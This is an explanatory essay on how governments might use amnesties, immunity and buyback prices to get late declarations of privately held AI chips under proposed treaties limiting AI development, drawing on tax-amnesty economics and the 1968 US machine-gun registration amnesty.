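# Amnesty periods and safe harbors for late declaration of privately held AI chips

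## What a baseline chip declaration is and why late declarers might be forgiven

An amnesty for AI chips would be a fixed period in which people and companies could declare chips they had failed to report to the government, without the usual penalty. No government has held one. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements that would limit AI development by controlling the hardware it runs on. Such an agreement needs a full initial count of how many chips exist, who owns them and where they are. This count is called the baseline declaration, and inspectors would check everything afterwards against it. Some owners will miss the deadline, a few of them on purpose, and a government then has to choose between punishing them and making it easy for them to come forward late.

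### Why a treaty would count chips

An AI chip is an integrated circuit designed mainly to carry out the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions that AI models require. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, is the usual standard for comparison. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, says in the *Summary* of its treaty proposal that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the H100's price as $40,000, which is far too expensive for a phone component.

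AI chips are easier to track than software, which can be copied for free and sent across borders unseen. Chips are physical and expensive, and few companies can supply them: Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that TSMC needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and rough location of computing power among the few properties of AI development that outsiders could verify now or soon, and adds that only a small number of companies have much of it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that such verification matters because whether states can agree at all may depend on whether each can tell that the others are complying.

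Registering only new chips as they leave the factory would be simpler than also declaring existing ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches roughly this kind of scheme, in which producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. MIRI argues that existing chips still matter, even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not on their share of the total. A hundred thousand unmonitored chips are just as useful to a secret project whether the world has one million chips or fifty million. Inspectors also can't check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. Remote location checks might help one day, but owners of today's chips can decline the firmware update these would need.

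Plan A, a rival to proposals for stopping AI development, would also count chips. Written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, it would let capabilities keep rising under a shared ceiling, and would register chip factories, buyers and data centers so that both Washington and Beijing know where the chips are. Critics called this a surveillance state. The Astral Codex Ten essay compares it to the American rules on controlled medicines, under which factories and pharmacies register and submit to inspection while almost everyone else notices nothing. That comparison seems about right for large data centers, but less obviously so for a university department with a few servers in the basement, and most of the trouble with late declarations would probably arise in places like that.

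### What owners would have to declare

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban the largest training runs, restrict some research and monitor every sizeable collection of AI chips. The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The two differ mainly over who is in charge. The website version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-member council, whereas Scher and colleagues propose a Coalition Technical Body under a council that at first consists of the United States and China. Their provisions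 on declaring chips are almost word for word the same.

Both texts apply the duty to declare to a *covered chip cluster*, rather than to individual chips. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold is 15,840 trillion. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building total exactly 16 H100-equivalents, so they fall outside the rule. Adding a third server raises the total to 24, and the rule then covers all three.

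For each cluster, the state must register the location, the type and quantity of chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects (the links between chips, which largely determine whether the cluster can train a model or only run one). The register is due within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, and the state must update it at least every 90 days. An appendix to the MIRI draft uses a staged timetable that lets the search for the smallest clusters run into a second year, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction, and any planned transfer needs 14 days' notice. An owner who declares late and has already sold or moved some chips may well have breached the notice rule too.

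The threshold of 16 H100s is a compromise, and Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, which very few private individuals would spend, so the threshold spares hobbyists and people with old gaming consoles. MIRI likens a cluster of that size to the one at a well-funded university lab. The threshold also has to be low enough that a prohibited training run on undeclared chips would be impractically slow. How much lower it can go depends on what a state can find. In the commentary on If Anyone Builds It, the drafters rate data centers with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They chose 16 partly because smaller clusters would be even harder to find, though they leave room for a later cut to 8.

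Each state party must locate, inventory and consolidate the clusters within its borders, and its domestic law would require every owner above the threshold to report their hardware. The state can then check the reports against sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and send police where it suspects concealment.

Scher and colleagues rate eleven such methods by the size of cluster they can find. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, satellites, inspections and sales records all work very well. At 16 chips, satellites are no help, and inspections and sales records become unreliable. Only four methods keep the top rating: mandatory reporting, programs that pay willing owners or store their chips, sting operations, and monitoring of the black market. Two of the four depend on the owner's cooperation, so cooperation from owners, including late ones, matters most for the small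 clusters that the state is least able to find by itself.

Neither treaty contains an amnesty, a safe harbor or any immunity for an owner who declares late, and neither sets a penalty for that owner. The penalties for breaches of the chip rules fall on states, which may face extra monitoring, sanctions or an order to give up hardware. Each government would have to make failing to declare an offence under its own law before it could offer an amnesty for it.

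The whistleblower article comes closest to protecting late declarers. It forbids retaliation, including criminal action, against people who report violations in good faith, and it lists concealed chips as a violation. An owner who reported their own cluster might try to invoke it. But the people it lists are employees, contractors, suppliers, researchers and officials, and it doesn't address late declaration.

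### Who declares late

The same missed deadline can have very different people behind it.

Some owners don't know they have to declare their chips, and the definition of a cluster makes the duty easy to miss. A physics department might buy three servers on three separate grants, each well under the threshold, and put them in one building because that is where the cooling is. Nobody there thinks of the department as owning a regulated cluster. The draft's definition of an AI chip also covers hardware that wasn't designed for AI but could be repurposed for it, and owners of such hardware have even less reason to suspect that they must declare it.

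Other owners know about the rule but negligently miss the deadline. Examples include the liquidator of a failed startup with servers in storage, or a company whose compliance officer has left. The prospect of a fine encourages these owners to declare before the deadline but can discourage them afterwards, because declaring late means admitting the lapse.

Some owners have something to hide. They may have bought smuggled chips, or used income they never declared to the tax office. The penalty for lateness is a small part of their problem, because a declaration gives officials a serial number, an address and a name, and officials can then ask where the chips came from. These owners may hold a lot of hardware. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and the Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*,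 a campaign page, estimates 140,000 advanced chips for 2024 alone. The first estimate is imprecise, but even its low end is as many chips as a very large data center holds.

Smuggled chips raise a further problem that hidden income mostly does not, because the smugglers may have broken another country's law. Sending chips to China against American export rules is primarily an American offence. A Chinese promise not to prosecute the present owner would not bind an American prosecutor, and an American promise might do little to reassure an owner who mainly fears Chinese customs or losing the chips. Both governments would have to forgive such an owner to reassure them fully.

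A government can rarely tell which late declarers made an honest mistake, because all of them can claim not to have known about the requirement. Any terms it offers a physics department that didn't know the rule will also be available, to some extent, to a buyer of smuggled chips.

### What a government can offer

An *amnesty period* is a fixed period during which people who broke or missed a rule can comply without the usual penalty. A *safe harbor* is a standing rule that protects anyone who meets its conditions, and it need not have a closing date. A government could run a chip amnesty for 60 days after the declaration deadline, or it could write a permanent safe harbor into law that exempts from fines anyone who declares within 30 days of learning that they own a covered cluster. Either would help physics departments that declare late. *Voluntary disclosure* is less generous, because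 an owner who reports a past violation before the authorities find it still gets a penalty, though a lower one.

A late declaration may also reveal another offence, which the amnesty may or may not cover. Suppose a company holds 40 smuggled H100s that it bought through a middleman. If the amnesty covers only lateness, the company avoids the late-filing fine but gives prosecutors evidence of smuggling. *Use immunity* also prevents prosecutors from using the declaration, or any evidence they derive from it, against the person who made it. If the declaration names the middleman and investigators then find the payment in the middleman's accounts, they can't use that payment against the company. They can still prosecute if customs officers had built a case from other sources. Under *transactional immunity*, the state promises not to prosecute the declared offence at all, wherever the evidence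 comes from.

Use immunity protects an owner less the more evidence the authorities already have, and the owner usually can't find out how much that is. The two sides may also dispute whether a particular piece of evidence was really independent of the owner's declaration. Transactional immunity is easier for an owner to trust, but it requires the state to give up cases it could have won without the owner's help.

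The state can also offer a *buyback price*, a payment for an item that the owner surrenders. At about $31,000 a chip, the mid-2025 price behind the $500,000 figure, the company's 40 chips would be worth about $1.25 million. A government that offered full price would be paying an owner for smuggled goods. If it offered much less, a black-market buyer could outbid it.

Payment belongs with surrender, which is different from declaration. An owner who surrenders a chip gives it up, while under the MIRI draft an owner who declares one keeps it and accepts monitoring. Large data centers stay in place and in private hands, with inspectors and cameras added. Smaller clusters may have to move into a bigger monitored facility, which their owners then use remotely, much as cloud customers already do. The draft describes this as not very onerous, though an owner with confidential data on the machines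 might disagree. Declaration still requires much less of owners than surrender does, so an amnesty could attract people who would never hand anything in.

Scher and colleagues allow for paying chip owners. Governments could buy chips outright, subsidize electricity for owners who move their chips into monitored facilities, and buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them in secret. They cite the US government's constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation. They do not name a price or link payment to whether an owner declares late.

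### How to tell whether a count is complete

The point of forgiving anyone is a better count, so a government needs some measure of how good the count is. Completeness is the share of covered items that owners in fact declared:

$$C = \frac{D}{S}$$

*D* is the number of covered chips declared, and *S* is the number that owners should have declared. Officials can calculate *D* by adding up the forms, but nobody observes *S*, so it has to be estimated. Without that estimate, a large *D* doesn't show whether owners declared most of the chips they should have.

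Suppose owners declare one million H100-equivalents. If the true stock is 1.05 million, the declaration is 95 percent complete and 50,000 are missing. If the true stock is two million, it is 50 percent complete and one million are missing. The government would announce the same total in both cases. If an amnesty then brought in 20,000 more, that could be 40 percent of what was missing or 2 percent.

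Completeness also depends on whether one counts chips or owners. Suppose that, in the 1.05 million case, ten companies own 100,000 chips each and a thousand small owners have 50 each. If only the ten companies declare, completeness is 95 percent by chips and 1 percent by owners. The real distribution is similarly lopsided, according to Scher and colleagues, with the vast majority of AI chips in relatively few facilities. An amnesty that then brought in all the small owners would raise completeness by owners from 1 to 100 percent, but completeness by chips would rise by less than five points. The chip count is the better guide to danger, although the 50,000 undeclared chips would make a formidable cluster if someone gathered them together.

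Analysts could estimate a country's chip stock by adding the chips made there to those imported, then subtracting those exported or destroyed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes that inspectors compare a chip registry with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchase records of large users. Some of the paperwork already exists. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, American rules introduced with the January 2026 policy of selling certain chips to China require chipmakers to run bank-style identity checks on their customers.

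The number of missing chips is the estimated stock, *S*, minus the declared total, *D*, so any error in *S* carries over in full. If owners declare 1 million chips and analysts estimate the stock at 1.05 million, give or take 10 percent, the number missing could be anywhere from zero to 155,000. That range is about three times as large as the 50,000 they are looking for. Smuggled chips add to the uncertainty because they disappear from one country's records without appearing in another's. A government might therefore be unable to show that an amnesty worked, even if it did.

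### The case against forgiving anyone

The first objection to forgiving late owners, whatever their motives, is that it rewards delay. An owner who declared on time paid for inspectors, perhaps moved the servers across the country, and has had cameras in the building ever since, while one who waited avoided all of this and used the chips freely for months. If both then get the same treatment, the first owner would have been better off waiting. Owners will remember this at the next deadline, and if they expect another amnesty, they will treat the day it closes as the real deadline.

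The other complaint is that extra time makes it easier to hide chips, which are small, valuable and easy to move. Someone with 24 of them can split the set into two lots of 12, put them in different buildings, and fall below the threshold in an afternoon. The draft forbids this, but an inspector who arrives months later will struggle to prove it. Scher and colleagues concede that their own staged deadlines might give states more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Their plan sends officials to the major sites on the first day to prevent anyone from secretly removing chips, and an extra 60 or 200 days of tolerance would work against that.

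An amnesty looks worse still between rival powers. Scher and colleagues reject purely voluntary submission of chips partly because the United States and China will each assume that the other is hiding some. An amnesty differs from voluntary submission because it keeps the duty to declare and waives only the penalty, but a suspicious rival may not give that difference much weight. A state that announces leniency for its own late declarers can also excuse any undeclared cluster a foreign inspector finds by claiming that the owner was about to come forward.

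These objections are serious, but they apply more to some late declarers than to others. An owner whose chips are already well hidden when the amnesty opens gains little from more time to hide them, and the state loses little by offering it. The damage comes from owners who have hidden nothing yet and would have declared on day 120 if they hadn't known they could wait until day 300.

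## How an owner decides whether to declare or hide

An owner with unregistered chips can come forward or keep quiet, and both choices carry some risk. Economists who study tax evasion and pollution usually treat this kind of decision as a comparison of two gambles. The simplest version assumes a *risk-neutral* owner, who cares only about the average result and would pay exactly $100,000 to escape a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million. Such an owner declares if

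$$P - c - qS > (1 - p)V - pF$$

The left side is the value of declaring. *P* is the buyback price if the owner surrenders the chips, or the value of continued use under monitoring if the owner keeps them. *c* is the cost of declaring, such as lawyer's fees or moving servers. *q* is the chance that the state punishes the owner despite its promise, and *S* is the owner's loss from that punishment.

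The right side is the value of hiding. *V* is what the hidden chips are worth to the owner, *p* is the chance that inspectors find them, and *F* is the fine the owner then pays in addition to losing the chips.

Every term is the owner's own estimate. An owner who believes inspectors find one in twenty hidden clusters will act on that estimate, even if inspectors would find half.

### A worked example with sixteen chips

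Take 16 H100s worth $500,000 and a fine of $1 million. (The duty to declare starts just above 16, but the round number is easier to follow.) If the chance of detection is 20 percent, hiding is worth $200,000:

$$0.8 \times 500{,}000 - 0.2 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 200{,}000$$

If the chance is 5 percent, hiding is worth $425,000:

$$0.95 \times 500{,}000 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 425{,}000$$

Suppose for now that declaring costs nothing and the owner trusts the state completely. A buyback then has to pay just over $200,000 in the first case, which is 40 percent of the market price, and just over $425,000 in the second. A price below market can be enough because the risk of detection makes hiding the chips worth less than their market price. Detection costs this owner $1.5 million, including the chips and the fine, so each percentage point of *p* lowers the value of hiding by $15,000.

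| Chance of detection | Value of hiding | Break-even buyback price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $425,000 | $26,600 |
| 10% | $350,000 | $21,900 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $12,500 |
| 30% | $50,000 | $3,100 |
| 33.3% | $0 | $0 |

Above one in three, the owner does better to hand the chips over for nothing.

Raising the fine deters much less when detection is unlikely. Doubling it to $2 million lowers the value of hiding by $200,000 if the chance of detection is 20 percent, but by only $50,000 if the chance is 5 percent. To bring the value of hiding down to $200,000 for the owner who expects a 5 percent chance, the state would need a fine of $5.5 million, eleven times the price of the chips. Many small owners couldn't pay that, and raising a fine beyond what someone owns doesn't deter them further unless it is backed by prison.

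Each dollar added to the buyback price makes declaring worth a dollar more to the owner, whatever the chance of detection, but the state also pays the higher price to owners who would have declared for less.

An owner's decision can depend as much on trust in the state's promise of immunity as on the payment offered. Suppose the state offers $250,000 and declaring costs $20,000. An owner who fully trusts the promise and expects a 20 percent chance of detection declares, because declaring is worth $230,000 and hiding is worth $200,000. If the same owner sees a 10 percent chance that the promise fails and the $1 million fine follows anyway, declaring is worth only $130,000, and the owner keeps the chips hidden. Removing that doubt is therefore worth $100,000 to the owner, and the state doesn't have to pay any cash for it. The problem is worse for smuggled chips, because two governments have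 to keep their promises. If the owner sees a 5 percent chance that one government breaks its promise and a 20 percent chance that the other does, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one does is 24 percent.

An owner who can keep the chips is much easier to persuade to declare them. If monitoring makes the chips a tenth less useful, *P* is $450,000, and after the same $20,000 in costs, declaring is better than hiding even when the chance of detection is only 5 percent. This doesn't apply to an owner who wants the chips for a training run that the treaty forbids, because monitored use is worth little to that owner and *V* may be well above the market price.

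The chance of detection also depends on how long the owner means to hide. An inspectorate that finds 5 percent of hidden clusters each year finds about 23 percent over five years. A dealer who plans to resell the chips next month therefore has less to fear from it than a company that wants to run them until they wear out. (The company does at least get some use out of them first.)

### How lenient the state should be

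A free pardon is only one of the terms a state could offer. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out the best terms for people who report their own violations. In their model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and the authority examines each person with probability *p*. Anyone it catches pays a sanction *s*. Anyone who confesses pays a smaller sum, *r*, and escapes examination. People confess if

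$$r \le ps$$

An owner who faces a 20 percent chance of examination and a $1 million sanction will pay up to $200,000 to settle the matter. Kaplow and Shavell show that the state should charge that full amount. The average cost of a violation then stays the same, so violations don't increase, and the authority saves the cost of examining everyone who confessed.

Rearranging the chip inequality gives theirs. The rearrangement ignores *c* and *q* and assumes that the owner keeps the chips at full value and pays a late fee *r*. Detection would cost the owner *V* + *F*, so the owner will pay any fee up to *p*(*V* + *F*). That is $300,000 when the chance of detection is 20 percent and $75,000 when it is 5 percent. A permanent safe harbor with no fee would make lateness cheaper, and some owners would then be late on purpose. A single unforeseen amnesty avoids this because owners decided whether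 to miss the deadline before they heard of it.

The basic result assumes that people are risk-neutral and know *p*, that examinations are always accurate, and that handling a confession costs nothing. Risk-averse people gain even more from swapping a gamble for a fixed charge, and Kaplow and Shavell find that errors in examination increase the relative advantage of self-reporting. Administrative cost is a more serious difficulty, because the state has to process everyone who confesses instead of only the fraction it would have caught. If an examination costs $50,000 and *p* is 20 percent, each confession saves an average of $10,000 in examinations. Because the state would have done the paperwork for 20 percent of these people anyway, the scheme loses money once paperwork costs more than $12,500 a case. This objection is weaker for a chip register than for an offense like an illegal left turn,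 because the state wants the records that the paperwork produces.

Kaplow and Shavell also argue that the discount should be larger when the police have less evidence. American states did something similar in the tax amnesties of the 1980s, often excluding or only partly forgiving people they had already told of a suspected debt (Leonard and Zeckhauser, 1987, *Amnesty, Enforcement, and Tax Policy*).

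In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the harm is over by the time anyone confesses. Hidden chips can go on doing harm, like a leaking chemical drum. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) analyzes this kind of case. In its model, firms that report a violation always clean up efficiently, whereas silent firms clean up only when the authority catches them. If 100 owners each hide a cluster and inspectors find 20 percent, 20 clusters come under monitoring, compared with 100 if the terms persuade every owner to report. Innes adds that the state can threaten silent firms with stiffer penalties at no cost, and so get the same deterrence from less inspection. The benefit from extra cleanup requires that cleaning up after the violation still does some good. For chips it usually would, though monitoring can't undo a forbidden training run that has already finished.

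Innes later found that self-reporting brings another saving, because firms that expect to report spend less on avoiding detection (summarized in Rablen and Samuel 2021, *Self-reporting and Market Structure*). They also point out that all these models assume many small firms. This assumption is reasonable for the owners of 24-chip clusters, but poor for the handful of companies that own most of the world's AI chips. In Rablen and Samuel's own model, which has a few large competitors, self-reporting always raises social welfare but can lower compliance, depending on how concentrated the market is and whether enforcement costs rise with the size of the firm.

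Owners differ in how likely they think detection is, and an amnesty on fixed terms attracts those who think it most likely. According to Kaplow and Shavell, some people never report partly because they know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be caught. A chip amnesty would therefore tend to bring in the clusters that inspectors were most likely to find anyway and miss the best-hidden ones.

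However, declarations can also make hiding riskier for the remaining owners. Leonard and Zeckhauser note that each person who comes forward leaves fewer for the authorities to look for, and may give them information about others. Suppose inspectors have a list of 100 suspected sites, all guilty, and can visit 20, so each owner faces a 20 percent chance of a visit. If half of the owners declare, inspectors can visit 20 of the remaining 50. The chance rises to 40 percent, and the value of hiding becomes negative on the figures above. This depends on inspectors having the list, since owners whom nobody suspects are no worse off unless someone who declares bought from the same middleman.

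### Why an owner would change course

An owner who has decided to hide chips can be expected to keep hiding them unless something changes. A column published by the World Economic Forum (2015) makes this point about tax evaders and gives an example of such a change. In early 2010, Germany acquired account data from an employee of a bank in a tax haven, and voluntary disclosures rose sharply immediately afterwards, presumably because many evaders thought their own names might be in the files.

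Similar evidence comes from Switzerland, which joined an international exchange under which third parties report the financial assets that Swiss residents hold in 97 partner countries. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) compares people affected by the exchange with an unaffected control group, and attributes seven in ten of the voluntary disclosures to the exchange. The nearest equivalent for chips is the seller's record of who bought which serial numbers. Owners who learn that the government has those records should raise their estimate of *p*, whatever the amnesty offers.

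Before Massachusetts opened a three-month tax amnesty in October 1983, the state seized assets from alleged delinquents in well-publicized raids, and new legislation stiffened the penalties for evasion. Officials had expected to collect at most $20 million but collected $85 million, and over 60 percent of the payments came from taxpayers who had never filed anything about the tax in question. Leonard and Zeckhauser describe such a package as twisting the schedule of penalties, with lower penalties now and higher ones later. They concede that nobody can separate the effect of the amnesty from that of tougher enforcement, because no comparable state had tried one without the other. In *Tax Amnesties*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, Le Borgne and Baer (2008) conclude that successful tax amnesties are the exception and that the best of them relied on better enforcement.

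Yet some people come forward even when enforcement stays the same, and two papers from 1991 explain this by a change in the evader's own life. In the model in *The Economics of Tax Amnesties* (Malik and Schwab, 1991), people don't know how unpleasant evasion will be until they have tried it. Those who later find they would rather be honest use the amnesty to correct their returns. A company hiding a cluster might make the same discovery as it learns how many employees know about the machines and how hard repairs are to arrange.

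Andreoni (1991), in *The desirability of a permanent tax amnesty*, explains late declaration by bad luck instead. Taxpayers choose how much income to hide, and some then suffer a loss they couldn't insure against. Becoming poorer makes them less willing to risk an audit, so they take the amnesty while luckier taxpayers keep hiding income. This explanation requires that people are risk-averse, become more so as they get poorer, and can suffer a loss after their first report. If they could foresee everything, nobody would plan to use the amnesty. In Andreoni's worked example, the amnesty has no effect on risk-neutral people, so the simple inequality, which assumes risk neutrality, can't explain these late declarers.

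### What an expected second amnesty does to the first

Andreoni's amnesty is permanent, so everyone can plan around it, and cheating rises. But only people who think they might use the amnesty cheat more, and when they use it, the government also collects tax on income they would have hidden anyway, so revenue can rise. In the worked example, where people's risk of bad luck is spread evenly from zero to certainty, revenue rises if more than half of them were cheating to begin with.

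This defense is weaker for chips. A treasury that is paid two years late can charge interest and end up roughly as well off as if it had been paid on time, but inspectors who learn of a cluster two years late have still missed two years of its operation.

Malik and Schwab find that people report less income as an amnesty becomes more likely, so the government has to weigh the tax it loses at first against what the amnesty later brings in. The owner of the 16 chips can have a similar reason to wait. Suppose the state offers $250,000 for them and the owner, who puts the lifetime chance of detection at 20 percent, would accept. Then suppose the owner is certain that the same offer will return in a year, and sees a 5 percent chance of detection before then. Detection would cost the owner the $250,000 payment and the $1 million fine, so waiting costs $62,500 on average. If chips that cost $500,000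 last about five years, a year's use should be worth about $100,000, so the owner waits. If the second offer were only $200,000, the owner would do better to declare now.

Bayer, Oberhofer and Winner (2014), in *The Occurrence of Tax Amnesties*, get the same effect without bad luck or self-discovery, by assuming that people discount future fines. In their model the marginal fine, which is the fine on the last dollar hidden, rises with the amount hidden. Taxpayers hide income up to the point where the marginal fine equals

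$$\frac{t}{p} \times \frac{1 - \delta\varphi}{\delta(1 - \varphi)}$$

Here *t* is the tax rate, *φ* is the probability people assign to an amnesty, and *δ* is the weight they put on future payments, where 1 means full weight. With *δ* at 0.8, the second fraction is 1.25 if they expect no amnesty and 1.5 if they give it even odds, so the prospect of an amnesty leads them to hide more. With *δ* at 1, the fraction is always 1 and the prospect makes no difference. When an amnesty is held, people declare enough to bring the fraction down to 1, whatever they had expected. The model therefore implies that a government that lets people hope for an amnesty and then refuses to hold one gets fewer declarations than if nobody had hoped for one.

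Bayer and colleagues also tested the idea on American states from 1981 to 2011. A state was more likely to hold an amnesty if more of the other states had held one the year before. They take those other amnesties as a sign that the state's taxpayers expected one too. They conclude that amnesties are partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect one pay less tax and the shortfall makes the government more likely to hold it. But this measure of expectations is indirect, and state governments may have been copying each other.

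Governments usually announce that an amnesty will never be repeated. Leonard and Zeckhauser doubt that governments can commit to this, since an amnesty that made sense once may make sense again, and the administration that collects the benefits can leave the costs to its successors. According to *Tax Amnesties and Tax Revenues* (Alm and Beck, 1990), an amnesty can reduce compliance if taxpayers expect another one with lax enforcement.

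### Owners who do not do the calculation

Taxpayers are more honest than a calculation like this predicts. In the mid-1980s the chance of a federal audit in the United States was below 1 percent and the penalties were low, yet Leonard and Zeckhauser put evasion at only about 20 percent of the tax due. This is partly because employers deduct tax from wages, which leaves most employees little to hide, and partly because many people think they should pay. Leonard and Zeckhauser worry that an amnesty weakens this sense of duty by making the offence seem forgivable. A chip register would start with little sense of duty to weaken, because hardly anyone has yet had reason to feel guilty about an unregistered server.

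People may also refuse on principle. Many of the young Americans who evaded the Vietnam draft did so because they honestly disagreed with their government. Someone who regards a chip register as the start of a surveillance state may not declare whatever they are paid, and payment might even confirm the suspicion. Distrust is a milder problem, and is partly captured by *q* and *S*. But an owner may have no idea how to estimate *q*, or may fear something outside the terms of the amnesty, such as a later law confiscating registered chips, which immunity from prosecution doesn't address.

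Ignorant owners don't weigh declaring against hiding, because they don't know they have anything to declare. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a firm that doesn't realize one of its chemicals is on the list of regulated toxic substances. Some owners may prefer not to find out, since a company that has checked and found a covered cluster can no longer claim that it failed to declare by mistake. Procrastinators know about the rule and intend to comply, but they put it off because the form takes an afternoon now and the fine would come later. Bayer and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people imagine bad events as further away than good ones.

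A longer amnesty period helps both of these groups. If a fifth of the remaining unaware owners hear about the rule each month, 36 percent will have heard after two months, 74 percent after six months and 93 percent after a year. Procrastinators get more reminders, but many will probably wait until the last week however long the period is, so a well-publicized closing date may matter more for them than the period's length.

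An owner who wants to hide can use the same months to split up the cluster and destroy invoices. If this cuts the chance of detection from 20 percent to 5 percent, the value of hiding rises by $225,000, and the $250,000 offer that would have been enough on the first day is then far too low. Moving a few servers takes days, while uninformed owners take months to learn about the rules, so most of this damage probably comes early in the period. A government could limit it by collecting sellers' records before it announces the amnesty, at least for chips sold openly.

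## The 1968 United States machine-gun amnesty

In November 1968 the United States gave anyone with an unregistered machine gun 30 days to register it for free, and promised not to use the paperwork against them. Unlike many gun amnesties, this one let owners keep their weapons, as the draft chip treaty would let owners keep declared chips. The declarations went into a national register that the government still uses. This is probably the closest precedent for a chip amnesty, but the records are poor, and several of the people who have written about it are collectors who want another amnesty.

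### Late registration before 1968

Congress passed the National Firearms Act in 1934 in response to gangland crimes such as the St. Valentine's Day Massacre. *National Firearms Act*, a short history by the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), lists what the act covered: machine guns, silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and a catch-all class of "any other weapons", which includes guns disguised as pens or canes. Making or transferring most of these incurred a $200 tax, a severe sum in 1934, and owners had to register them with the Treasury. ATF now keeps the register.

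People who already had such a gun got 60 days to register it. Eric Larson, who has testified to Congress several times about errors in the register, described the procedure in the magazine *Small Arms Review* in 2000. The owner filled in a form in duplicate and sent it to the local tax collector, who approved it and returned one copy. Owners paid no tax and gave no photograph or fingerprints. If someone was found to have held an unregistered gun for 60 days, courts would presume they had acquired it after the act took effect, though they could try to prove otherwise.

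The Treasury kept accepting registrations for many years after the 60 days ended. Some late owners attached a statement explaining that they hadn't known about the rule or had inherited the gun. Officials handled these cases like overdue taxes but charged no penalty. On some forms, a regional official had to decide whether the owner had broken the law on purpose. If not, the form got a stamp reading "NONWILLFUL VIOLATION -APPROVAL RECOMMENDED". Bardwell (1995), in a set of opinionated notes on firearms cases, gives as typical examples a soldier's war souvenir and a Thompson submachine gun bought before 1934 that the owner never got round to registering.

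This was a safe harbor of a sort, but it depended on the official's judgment. An owner had to send in what amounted to a confession before learning whether it would be believed. The Treasury could also pass the information to state authorities, who could prosecute the owner if the gun was illegal under state law. Owners therefore had good reason not to come forward unless they had an innocent explanation and the gun was legal in their state.

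### Why the Supreme Court forced a change

Federal prosecutors in northern Texas charged a man named Haynes with knowingly possessing an unregistered firearm. He argued that registering it would have meant giving evidence against himself, which the Fifth Amendment says nobody can be forced to do. The lower courts disagreed, but in January 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction in *Haynes v. United States*, with only Chief Justice Warren dissenting.

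The decision depended on who had to register. Anyone who had made, bought or imported a gun in compliance with the act's other rules was exempt, so the duty fell almost entirely on people who had broken those rules. They had to give the Treasury their name and address, where they kept the gun, and any felony convictions. Because failing to register was itself an offence, they could comply only by admitting to an earlier one.

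The government replied that Haynes's offense was possession, not failure to register. On its reading, the crime was accepting a gun that no earlier owner had registered, so nothing Haynes did afterwards mattered. The Court concluded from the wording and legislative history that the two offenses were the same. The government also pointed out that some people who had to register were innocent, such as someone who finds a lost gun. The Court agreed and therefore left the act standing, but it held that anyone who properly claimed the privilege against self-incrimination had a full defense.

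The government asked the Court to preserve the registration duty by barring prosecutors from using the forms. The Court refused, noting that another statute still required tax offices to give prosecutors lists of people who had paid certain firearms taxes. It said that any grant of immunity would have to come from Congress.

ATF says the decision made the 1934 act "virtually unenforceable". Bardwell claims that people could freely make machine guns from January 1968 until the new law took effect in November, and that the amnesty was partly intended to cover the guns they made.

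A chip register would be easier to defend in court than the 1934 register, because the duty would apply to every owner above the threshold and most of them would have done nothing wrong. The Court had long treated ordinary tax returns differently from forms aimed at suspects. A duty to declare late is harder to defend, because everyone who does so admits to having missed the deadline. A government that keeps the duty in force after the deadline is again demanding an admission under threat of punishment. An individual American owner might then have a defense like Haynes's unless the law gave immunity. Companies lack the privilege against self-incrimination, so the argument would help a hobbyist with three servers more than a startup with thirty.

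### What section 207 promised

The U.S. Congress rewrote the firearms act that October in *Public Law 90-618* (1968), better known as the Gun Control Act. Larson found that the Treasury had raised the idea of an amnesty before *Haynes*, at congressional hearings in 1965, when it wanted to bring bazookas, grenades and deactivated war-trophy machine guns into the register.

Section 207(b) set out the amnesty. It required anyone with an unregistered firearm of a covered kind to register it within the 30 days after the new rules took effect on 1 November. Nothing that a "natural person" had to submit or keep to register could be used "directly or indirectly, as evidence against such person" in a criminal case about a past or current offence.

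This is use immunity, and the word "indirectly" extends it to evidence that prosecutors derive from the form, such as a gun they find with a search warrant based on the form. The protection didn't cover crimes the owner committed later.

The clause covered only a "natural person", meaning a human being, so it did not protect a corporation that registered a gun. This probably mattered little in 1968, when the typical late declarer was a veteran or a collector. But companies and universities would own most of the covered chip clusters, so a legislature that copied the 1968 wording would protect almost none of the late declarers it hoped to attract.

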